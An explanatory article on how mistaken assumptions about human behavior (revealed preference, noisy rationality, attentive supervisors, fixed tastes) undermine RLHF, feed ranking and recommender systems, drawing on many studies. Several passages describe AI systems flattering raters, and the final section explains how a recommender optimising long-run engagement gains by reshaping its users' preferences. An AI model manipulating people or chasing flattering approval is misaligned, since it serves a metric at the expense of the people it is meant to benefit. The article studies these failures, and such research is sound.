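# How wrong built-in models of human behavior cause failures in deployed AI systems

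## What a built-in model of human behavior is

A built-in model of human behavior is a set of assumptions about how people choose, act or respond. AI systems that serve people, predict them or learn from them all contain one, even if nobody wrote it down. A video service that recommends more of what a viewer clicked last week depends on clicks showing what the viewer wants. A car that steers itself under a driver's supervision depends on the driver watching the road. A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings depends on the raters recognizing a good answer. When people behave otherwise, the system can fail even though every component works as intended.

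Much of the thinking about such failures is older than modern AI. Economists developed the formulas that machine-learning researchers now use to model how people choose. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, described decades ago what happens to operators when a machine does most of their job.

### Explicit and implicit models

Some models of human behavior are equations. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to predict how many commuters would ride BART, the new rail system around San Francisco. The official forecast was about 15% of work trips, which McFadden later attributed in Access Magazine to loose calculations about traffic between zones and a "dollop of BART boosterism". His team instead surveyed individual travelers and modeled how each would choose among the ways of getting to work. The model predicted a 6.3% share for BART, and the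 actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. One good forecast doesn't prove the equation right, but because the model was explicit, anyone could read it, compare it with what commuters did and correct it.

A model of human behavior can also be implicit, meaning that the design works only if people act in a certain way, even though nobody wrote an equation for how they act. Password rules are an example. Requiring a capital letter, a digit and a symbol makes passwords much harder to guess only if people place those characters unpredictably, and most people don't. *Strength of Passwords*, part of the digital identity guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a user who would have chosen "password" and is likely to choose "Password1!" instead. Analyses of leaked passwords showed that the rules helped less than their inventors had thought.

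In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), the sociologist Madeleine Akrich wrote that innovators inscribe a prediction about the world in the object they make, and she called the result a "script". Engineers can be only partly aware that they are writing one. *What's So Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025) reports interviews with engineers who build AI meant to collaborate with people. Some stated their assumptions about users outright, while others revealed them only when describing their projects. The most common assumption was that people deal with an AI much as they deal with each other, and several of the assumptions contradicted one another.

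Language models can pick up a model of human behavior from text without any engineer choosing it. According to *Social Priors* (2026), descriptions of how people use AI can shift a language model's expectations about its users, and therefore how much it trusts them and how it interprets evidence. Standard evaluations typically hold the user fixed, so they are unlikely to reveal this shift. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that language models overestimate how rational people are.

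### Four idealized people

Most of the assumptions in deployed systems describe one of four imaginary people.

In the rational-chooser model, people choose what they want, and their wants don't change. Feeds rely on this model when they treat clicks and watch time as a record of what people want. Designers also rely on it when they forget that recommendations can change the people who receive them. This creates a feedback loop in which the system learns from behavior that its own outputs have shaped.

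One built-in model treats a person as an expert who acts well and can recognize good work. Researchers who infer goals from behavior often call the person they observe an "expert" demonstrator, even when the person is fumbling with an unfamiliar control. The model is also wrong when raters approve answers that flatter them or merely sound right, and when an AI that learned a game by playing against copies of itself meets an ordinary human partner.

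Another idealization is the cooperative user, who knows what they want, explains it adequately, follows the rules and means no harm. Methods for aligning AI with its users tend to treat them as what *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) calls "oracles", people who know exactly what they want and have merely failed to say it. The best-known version of the assistance game, a formal setting in which an AI helps a person whose goal it must infer, also assumes that the person knows their own goal. Jo and colleagues object that people often arrive with half-formed goals and work them out as they go, so there may be no finished intention to recover. Vague requests, hostile users and road users who ignore traffic rules all break this idealization.

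The last model is of an attentive supervisor who watches a machine that nearly always works, notices the rare error and steps in. Crashes involving driver assistance are failures of this model, as are cases where an official or clinician approves a machine's recommendation without reading it.

The four overlap in practice. A chatbot's maker may count on its raters to be experts and on its users to cooperate and check the answers.

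### From choices to values

Economists have long modeled people as rational choosers. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states. Economists have largely declined to go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though the idea was influential and some still defend a version of it. Hausman (2012), a critic, quotes two economists who treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms.

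Revealed preference, in the sense that matters for AI, is the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Under Samuelson's definition, "prefers" just means "chooses", so a person who scrolls until 3 a.m. prefers to do so, and no observation could show otherwise. But we can't infer from this whether the scrolling serves that person. A designer who claims to give people what they want needs the stronger assumption, which can be false, that choices are good evidence of something beyond the choices themselves.

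People also make slips, so researchers usually soften the assumption. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, people pick better options more often, with random errors. The probability of choosing option *a* is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

where ∝ means "proportional to": compute exp(β × value) for every option, then divide each result by their sum. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Take β = 1 and two options worth 3 and 2. The weights are exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so the person chooses the better option with probability 20.1/27.5, or about 73%. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and at β = 5 the better option wins more than 99% of the time. Only the gap between the values matters, so options worth 103 and 102 give the same 73%.

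The same formula underlies most training on human feedback, in which developers adjust an AI model towards outputs that people rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the underlying premise that each person has a hidden reward function, which scores every possible output and generates the person's stated preferences. Developers ordinarily use one fixed value of β to represent how noisy all the feedback is. The paper proposes adjusting β so that comparisons probably distorted by bias count for less.

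The formula assumes more competence than it seems to. The errors it predicts have no consistent direction, and they become rarer as the gap in value between options grows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that to follow the formula exactly, a person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly and make mistakes only when choosing. The formula doesn't describe someone who can't work out what the options are worth because there are too many of them or too little time.

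Reward inference uses the formula in reverse to work out what a person values from their behavior or feedback. In the common version, the algorithm takes a candidate set of values and computes how probable the observed choices would be if the person held those values and chose as the human model describes. It repeats this for other candidates and keeps the set that makes the observed choices most probable. For example, if someone picks A over B 73% of the time and β is 1, the algorithm estimates that A is worth one point more than B to that person.

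The conclusion can be wrong in two ways. The first is imprecision. If the person does choose by the formula but the algorithm has seen only twenty choices, its estimate of the gap could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 2. With two thousand choices, the estimate would be within about a tenth of a point of the true gap.

Now suppose a person who, on reflection, values an evening class at 3 and an evening of television at 2. The benefits of the class come later, and at the moment of choosing this person counts later benefits at half their worth. The class feels like 1.5, and with β = 1 the television wins on about 62% of evenings. An algorithm that relies on noisy rationality concludes that television is worth half a point *more* than the class. Two thousand evenings only make the wrong answer firmer. The human model is misspecified, meaning that its form cannot match the real process however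 much data it gets: with true values of 3 and 2, no β of zero or above makes the better option the less popular one. (A wrong β alone would stretch or shrink the gap but leave the order intact.)

This short-sightedness is one of many systematic biases that behavioral economists have documented. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, list it with excessive optimism and the unequal weighting of gains and losses. They also give an example that doesn't involve psychology, in which a person steering a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls moves it the wrong way and the robot infers the wrong goal. No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters a great deal how much error the inference can tolerate. Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this.

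### The operator who was supposed to watch

The assumption that a human supervisor will stay attentive comes from factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can still leave that operator with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

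People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without practice and an operator who has not been controlling the process has no feel for its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop that feel. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because the plant's owners installed the computer to decide better or faster than the operator can.

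Fourteen years later, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field adopted. *Use* means that an operator chooses to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which shifts much of the responsibility from the operator to the people who designed the job.

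Researchers now call this kind of misuse overreliance. It means depending on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, and so accepting wrong outputs or handing over decisions one should have kept. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the term describes what people do, regardless of how they feel. A programmer in a hurry can doubt a chatbot's code and still paste it in. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use an example from before chatbots, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

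### Deciding whether the human model was to blame

One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the system would have worked had people behaved as its design assumed. Password rules would have worked if users had picked their capitals and symbols at random, so their failure came from the model of human behavior. In the *Royal Majesty* case, nothing the crew did could have kept the navigation system from malfunctioning, so the model of human behavior did not cause that fault. But the design also relied on the crew to notice a malfunction, and this safeguard failed because the crew did not behave as assumed.

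A bad objective is not a built-in model of human behavior either. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's software for managing its Flex delivery drivers dismissed people based mainly on punctuality, including drivers delayed by traffic or weather. The problem was that the software measured something drivers could not fully control.

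The test is informative only about behavior the design really depends on, because any machine would work if a perfect supervisor caught every error. A "yes" is a judgment about the design, not the operator. If nobody can watch a quiet screen for hours, it is not useful to call an operator careless for missing the only alarm of the night.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues estimated how often such assumptions are to blame. Their abstract refers to 1,524 incident reports, but their main result is based on 214 workplace incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news stories. They asked 202 workers which traits an AI should have for tasks they knew well, using twelve pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical, and asked 197 developers the same questions. They then used a language model to assess, from the coverage of each incident, whether the AI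 had shown a trait opposite to the one workers wanted, and whether the incident would still have happened without that mismatch. The mismatch was classified as a cause in 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6%. The researchers attributed about 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, because the developers in the survey favored a trait that workers did not want.

That is some evidence that developers misjudge what workers need. It doesn't estimate how often models of human behavior fail, because the study's question changes the AI and holds the people fixed, while the test above does the reverse. The traits are also very broad. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it "precise", and almost any machine error can be described as a lack of precision. The surveyed developers also may not be the people who built the systems in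 the news.

Ibrahim and colleagues made a narrower count from the same database. They had three language models label 1,339 incidents of all kinds and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three agreed, which left 147, or 11%. One of the researchers hand-coded a sample of 100 without seeing the labels, and the answers matched in 78 cases, a moderate level of agreement. This count comes closer to the test because it depends on what people failed to do, but it covers only people who trusted a machine too much. It would miss a feed built on wrong assumptions about what its viewers' clicks meant.

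## Treating clicks and watch time as what people want

A social media feed picks a few dozen posts for each user from far more than anyone could read. The company running it usually wants to keep people entertained because it sells their attention to advertisers. But *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too general to determine whether a particular person should see a particular post right now. Platforms therefore replace it with whether the person will click, like, share or keep watching, which they can predict from their own records.

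### From a click to a ranking

Social media platforms record when someone likes a post, replies to it or lingers on it. Engineers train a model on these records to predict how likely a user is to react in each of these ways to a post they haven't seen. When the user opens the app, the system removes clearly illegal material, gathers candidate posts, predicts the user's reactions to each, combines those predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

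The score depends heavily on how much each reaction counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite Twitter's published code, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). If only these two reactions counted, at that maximum ratio, a post with a 3% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like would score 0.03 × 27 + 0.05 = 0.86. It would rank above a post with an 80% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which would score 0.80.

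The platform relies on revealed preference when it treats a reaction as a sign that the user wanted the post. A furious reply adds as much to the score as a grateful one. The company makes the same assumption when it tests two versions of the ranking on random groups of users and keeps the one that people use more.

### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a hypothetical platform whose only goal is its users' welfare. The platform can observe what users do but not how much they benefit, so it maximizes engagement on the assumption that this serves them. Because advertising revenue plays no part in the platform's goal, any failure to serve its users would come from its model of human behavior.

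Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while "system 2" is reflective and looks ahead. They count system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Item *t* is worth v_t to system 2, with an average of v̄, and W is what the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it is done and gets nothing more from the session. But system 1 reacts faster, and if an item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. They call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness", from the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

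A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 is done, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. The second lasts for as long as system 1 stays hooked. The user sees at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, so the expected number is

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

This comes to 1 unwanted item at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9. The sum starts at p rather than 1 because system 1 also reacts to the last item that system 2 wanted. If that item doesn't appeal to system 1, the user leaves at once and the second phase has no items.

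Each unwanted item costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives the expected welfare S and the expected session length T:

E[S] = max( (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0 )

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The zero is there because system 2 also decides whether to open the app. If a visit would do more harm than good, the user stays away, and T is then 0 as well.

Take W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5, so that each wanted item brings a net gain of half a point.

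| Feed | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Content that interests for longer | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 11 items to 14. One reduces the user's benefit by three quarters and the other increases it, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart.

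If the platform makes its content more moreish, engagement keeps growing until p reaches 5/6. At that point sessions average 15 items and the visit is worth nothing to the user. If p rises any further, the user quits, so the platform sees engagement rise steadily before the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when p is the only thing that changes, the feed that maximizes engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare.

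Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too, so p and v̄ usually change together. If v̄ = 1.5 + p in the example and q stays at 0.9, welfare rises with engagement until p is about 0.68. It then falls while sessions keep getting longer, and reaches zero when p is about 0.93. Pushing for more engagement can therefore help or harm the user, depending on how high p already is. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills whichever bowl is emptying. This works well for salad, but a guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips may be hoping the host will move the bowl away.

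If p = 0 and each item had a fixed value, longer sessions would mean users were better off. The design would work if its model of people were correct, which is the criterion for attributing the failure to that model.

Treating system 2's preferences as what the user really wants is a judgment about welfare that no behavioral data can confirm, and someone who thinks an idle hour needs no justification could reject it. The model also assumes that system 2 knows what a visit will be worth on average, including the items it won't want, so nobody in the model keeps making visits that leave them worse off. People who keep underestimating how long they will stay could do worse than the zero in the formula.

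### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether a real feed had such a gap by comparing what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said about it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order and were asked, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

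The tweets selected by the algorithm were angrier than those in the chronological selection by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a moderate difference. They were also 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the reader's political opponents. After reading the algorithm's political tweets, people felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents.

Users asked whether they wanted such tweets rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The assumption that engagement shows what people want was therefore roughly right here for tweets in general, but wrong for political ones. Even for tweets in general, predicting ten kinds of behavior improved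 ratings only slightly over a list sorted by time.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time in a survey instead of scrolling past them. What people say in a survey can also differ from what is good for them. For example, someone may say they want fewer angry tweets because that answer sounds better.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. In the fall of 2024 they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each user. The posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would mean the same order of importance, and −1 the reverse). The values that the feed promoted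 from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the users' own, at −0.15. In a replication, this second correlation was still negative for Democrats but very slightly positive for Republicans.

The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched far less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. If people reply to posts they object to, a ranking system that counts replies as a strong sign of interest will show them more of those posts. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

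In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing ranking of the same posts less than randomly ordered feeds did. For these users, engagement was a worse-than-chance predictor of what they would put at the top.

### How creators respond

The feeds in these studies rank whatever people have posted, but creators also learn what ranks well. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement by improving quality, which users like, or by using tricks such as sensational headlines, which users dislike. Tricks raise engagement with less effort, but a user won't consume a post if its tricks outweigh its benefits.

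In the model, better posts tend to contain more tricks, because users tolerate more tricks in a better post before they leave. Suppose that a plain post is worth 1 to the user, that each unit of quality adds 1 and that each unit of tricks subtracts 1. The user will tolerate one unit of tricks in a post with no quality, and four in a post with three units of quality. Since competing through tricks takes less effort than competing through quality, creators add as many tricks as the user will tolerate, and both posts end up worth 0 to the user. If the platform instead recommended posts at random, creators would gain nothing by adding tricks or quality, and the user would get the plain post worth 1.

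This is a simplified case of one of the paper's theorems, that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Another theorem is that once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Making tricks harder to use can also lower the average quality of what people consume. These results show what can happen under the model's assumptions, but not how often it happens. Immorlica and colleagues also found the model's link between quality and tricks in Twitter data.

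### Counting clicks when choices are honest

Engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive and creators don't use tricks. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have no inner conflict. They choose by the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, so their choices reflect what they value. But a click counts the same whether the person mildly liked the item or loved it.

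In their model, a platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small minority and −1 to everyone else, with an average value of zero. When shown two popular items, a user picks one about 84% of the time. That leaves little room to increase engagement, so if the minority is small enough, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing niche items. If 5% of users are niche fans, the model's assumptions imply that they value a niche item at 19. Showing them one would raise their engagement only from 84% to nearly 100%, but their benefit per visit would rise from about 1.9 to about 19.

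As a remedy, Besbes and colleagues propose showing new users one item of each kind, then dropping the niche items for those who don't seem to want them. In their calculations, this raises average welfare by 51% to 54% and lowers engagement by 1.2% or less if the platform gives substantial weight to the future. A platform that gives weight only to the present visit loses 10.6% of its engagement.

The size of the gain comes largely from assuming that niche items have an average value of zero, which means that the fewer fans an item has, the more intensely they must love it. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with other distributions of taste. They still found large losses of welfare for tiny gains in engagement, but no real platform should expect 54%.

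### Evidence that behavior is a useful guide

Systems can still serve people better by using data on their behavior than by ignoring it. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* uses a large experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers personalized rankings and others the same list of bestsellers. Customers who saw personalized rankings searched and bought more. Although the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to its own profits, the researchers estimated that personalization substantially increased consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond the price they pay. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) note in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that these gains were uneven.

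The estimate comes from a model that infers how much people value products from how they searched and what they bought, so it assumes a form of revealed preference. That assumption seems much safer in a shop than in a feed, because paying for something is usually more deliberate than letting the next video play.

Evidence from the 2020 US election has also reassured some people about social media. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and more untrustworthy content, though they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

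A feed algorithm can change people's attitudes even if switching it off has no significant effect on them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, much as in the 2020 experiment. Switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off, so the system had changed the choices that were supposed to reveal their tastes. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological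 feed beforehand, and they may not be typical.

Neither experiment directly tests revealed preference, since a feed can waste someone's evening without changing their politics. The 2020 results are a better argument against treating the chronological feed as the healthy alternative, because people saw much more untrustworthy content in it.

### Ranking by something else, and what it costs

An alternative is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from participants' political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement,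 so it could hardly have shown people civil tweets from opponents even if they would have liked some.

Platforms already ask users what they want, to a degree. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes short surveys in the video feed in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests. Judged by the answers, Meta's earlier rules of thumb for identifying people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of the videos they identified as matches were not. Meta now trains a model to predict the survey answers and uses it in ranking. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the company reported better matching and retention, meaning that more people kept coming back. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven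 platforms likewise reached a consensus that ranking partly by survey answers can improve retention.

Retention is still behavior, but in the two-selves model it is more informative than session length because system 2 decides whether to come back. It is a coarse signal, though, because a user who finds the visit barely worthwhile returns just like one who benefits greatly. Surveys are limited too, because most people never answer one, which leaves platforms with far fewer answers than clicks to learn from.

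Another approach is to rank posts by their content. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, researchers used a browser extension to change how prominently 1,256 users of X saw posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Users felt less hostile towards the other party when these posts were moved down, and more hostile when they were moved up. According to Milli and colleagues, moving the posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared. Participants in their own study had often said they didn't want such posts.

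Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer trial that measured how such changes affect the time people spend on a platform. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and another added news from credible outlets. On average across the five alternatives, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit than people with normal feeds, but 19 seconds more on X. So at least on X, the existing ranking was not getting as much of people's time as it could have. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so changing feeds on phones as well could have larger effects.

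The alternatives slightly reduced hostility between the parties, but people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The added news and a ranker that promoted posts challenging political stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that those two may have displaced posts that people valued. Their rankers promoted what researchers considered good for society rather than what users want, so a feed built from users' own wishes would not necessarily reduce time spent by the same small amount.

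Such a feed is hard to build because people struggle to say what they want from one. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe their ideal feed, then used a language model to build it from real posts on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some participants, raising questions they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of lighthearted humor. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one built from their first description. The other participants revised their descriptions alone, using similar written guidance, and split almost evenly between their old and new feeds.

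## Assuming people stay the same while the system acts on them

Even a feed that matched a user's wishes perfectly today would go out of date, because people change, partly because of what the feed shows them. Engineers usually train recommenders as though the feed had no such effect. They model a click as depending on the item and the person's tastes, but not on the recommender that chose the item. That can be wrong even when tastes stay fixed, because people can click only on what the system shows them.

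### How exposure turns into evidence

The feedback loop starts when the system estimates a user's tastes from past behavior. The system shows the items that score highest on that estimate, and the user clicks on some of them. Engineers then retrain the model on those clicks, which changes the estimate, and the cycle repeats. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), biases in the data accumulate over these cycles, so popular items become more dominant and obscure ones stay obscure.

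Suppose two items are equally appealing, and people click on each 10% of the times they see it. The system has shown one item 900 times and the other 100 times, so it has recorded 90 clicks on the first and 10 on the second. A model that ignores how often each item was shown will treat the first as nine times better. If the system divides the next thousand views in proportion to clicks, it will show the items 900 and 100 times again, and the error will persist. If it gives all thousand views to the first item, the click totals become 190 and 10. The first item now looks nineteen times better, though the system has no new data on the second.

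Dividing clicks by views fixes this example but doesn't solve the whole problem. The second item's 10% rate comes from only 100 views, so the true rate could easily be from about 4% to 16%, and the system has to show the item more often to find out. The click rate also depends on what else was on the screen, since a good item gets fewer clicks beside an excellent one. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) cites evidence that discrete choice models, which predict what a person will pick from a given set of options, can reduce both distortions.

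### What the simulations found

Researchers rarely get enough access to a real platform to follow this loop for years, so they often simulate it. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared at each step, and every user picked one item, favoring those near the top of the list. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one based on what each item was actually worth to each user.

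The study measured how similar people's behavior became by pairing each user with the person whose tastes the recommender estimated to be closest, then dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two users who have each consumed ten items, five of them the same, score 5/15, or one third.

When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users' behavior became slightly more alike than it would have been with ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, users' behavior kept growing more alike, but users didn't get correspondingly more out of the items. Those whose behavior converged most generally benefited least. Nobody's tastes had changed, so an engineer who concluded from the data that people wanted the same things would have been wrong. Old click records are also a poor test for new recommenders,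 because they favor whichever one most resembles the system that produced them.

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this simulation from its published description, ran it 400 times for each recommender and got broadly similar results. But in a related paper, *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reported that changing one line of code among hundreds led to a very different conclusion. When they paired users by their true tastes instead of the recommender's estimate of those tastes, two of the recommenders made users' behavior *less* alike than the ideal recommender did.

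Both results could be right. A recommender can make people it has wrongly grouped more alike, while failing to lead people who really are similar to the same items. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and every recommender except the one that recommended items at random made those pairs more alike. So the finding partly holds, but a claim that recommenders make people more alike needs to specify which people.

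Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used real purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm to simulate two more years with eight recommenders. They retrained the recommenders every month and varied how often users followed the recommendations. In the Amazon simulation, following recommendations more often generally concentrated purchases on fewer products. One recommender raised the Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 means all items sell equally and values near 1 mean one item gets almost all the sales. In the Last.fm simulation the change was small.

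At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations often had more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. But each person's consumption became less varied over time at every level of use. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop, but it also occurred among users who didn't use recommendations at all, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were either generally popular items or items they had often consumed before, which could narrow their consumption even without recommendations.

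### When tastes change too

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that tastes are fixed. In its simulated model, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click typically raises the interest by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.46 of a step each time the item appears. At μ = −1 it falls by the same average amount. Mild interest or dislike therefore tends to become strong as the item keeps appearing.

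Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, interest in an item eventually becomes extreme if the system keeps showing it. This happens even with random recommendations, though slowly. It happens fastest when an accurate recommender always shows the current favorites, so improving the predictions makes the problem worse. Showing some items the system is less sure about usually slows the drift, and so does adding new items steadily enough that no item has to appear forever.

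The result depends on the assumption that nothing counteracts changes in a person's interests. But people get bored, and a person who skips a video about sailing may like sailing just as much afterwards.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) includes such a pull towards a person's original tastes in its model. The modeled platform never recommends harmful content, but users who reject its suggestions may find some elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, the best policy is to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, since every click keeps the user from looking elsewhere. Adding a penalty for harm to the system's objective, however large, then doesn't change the best policy.

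If people's tastes move towards what they consume, watching an acceptable film can make a harmful one more appealing later. Chee and colleagues tested recommendation policies on simulated users based on real film ratings, counting a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any aspect of it "severe". For science fiction, the policy that assumed fixed tastes led to harmful choices 5.4% of the time. A policy that accounted for changing tastes reduced this to 3.7% and raised the click rate from 75% to 81%.

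### Why a recommender can gain by changing its users

A recommender that plans ahead can also raise engagement by making its users easier to please. Suppose a user clicks on half of the items that suit their present tastes. A different series of items would get a click rate of only 40% for the first ten views, but would change the user's tastes so that the click rate rose to 80% afterward. Over a hundred views, serving the present tastes yields 50 clicks and changing them yields 4 + 72 = 76. A system that maximizes only the next click would never sacrifice those early clicks to change the user's tastes. One trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the long-run total has an incentive to do so, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate anyone.

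In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call such changes induced preference shifts and propose a way to forecast them before launch. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. For each point in a user's history, the network estimates the user's tastes at that point, and a version of the noisy-rationality formula converts these into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network to bring the predictions closer to the records.

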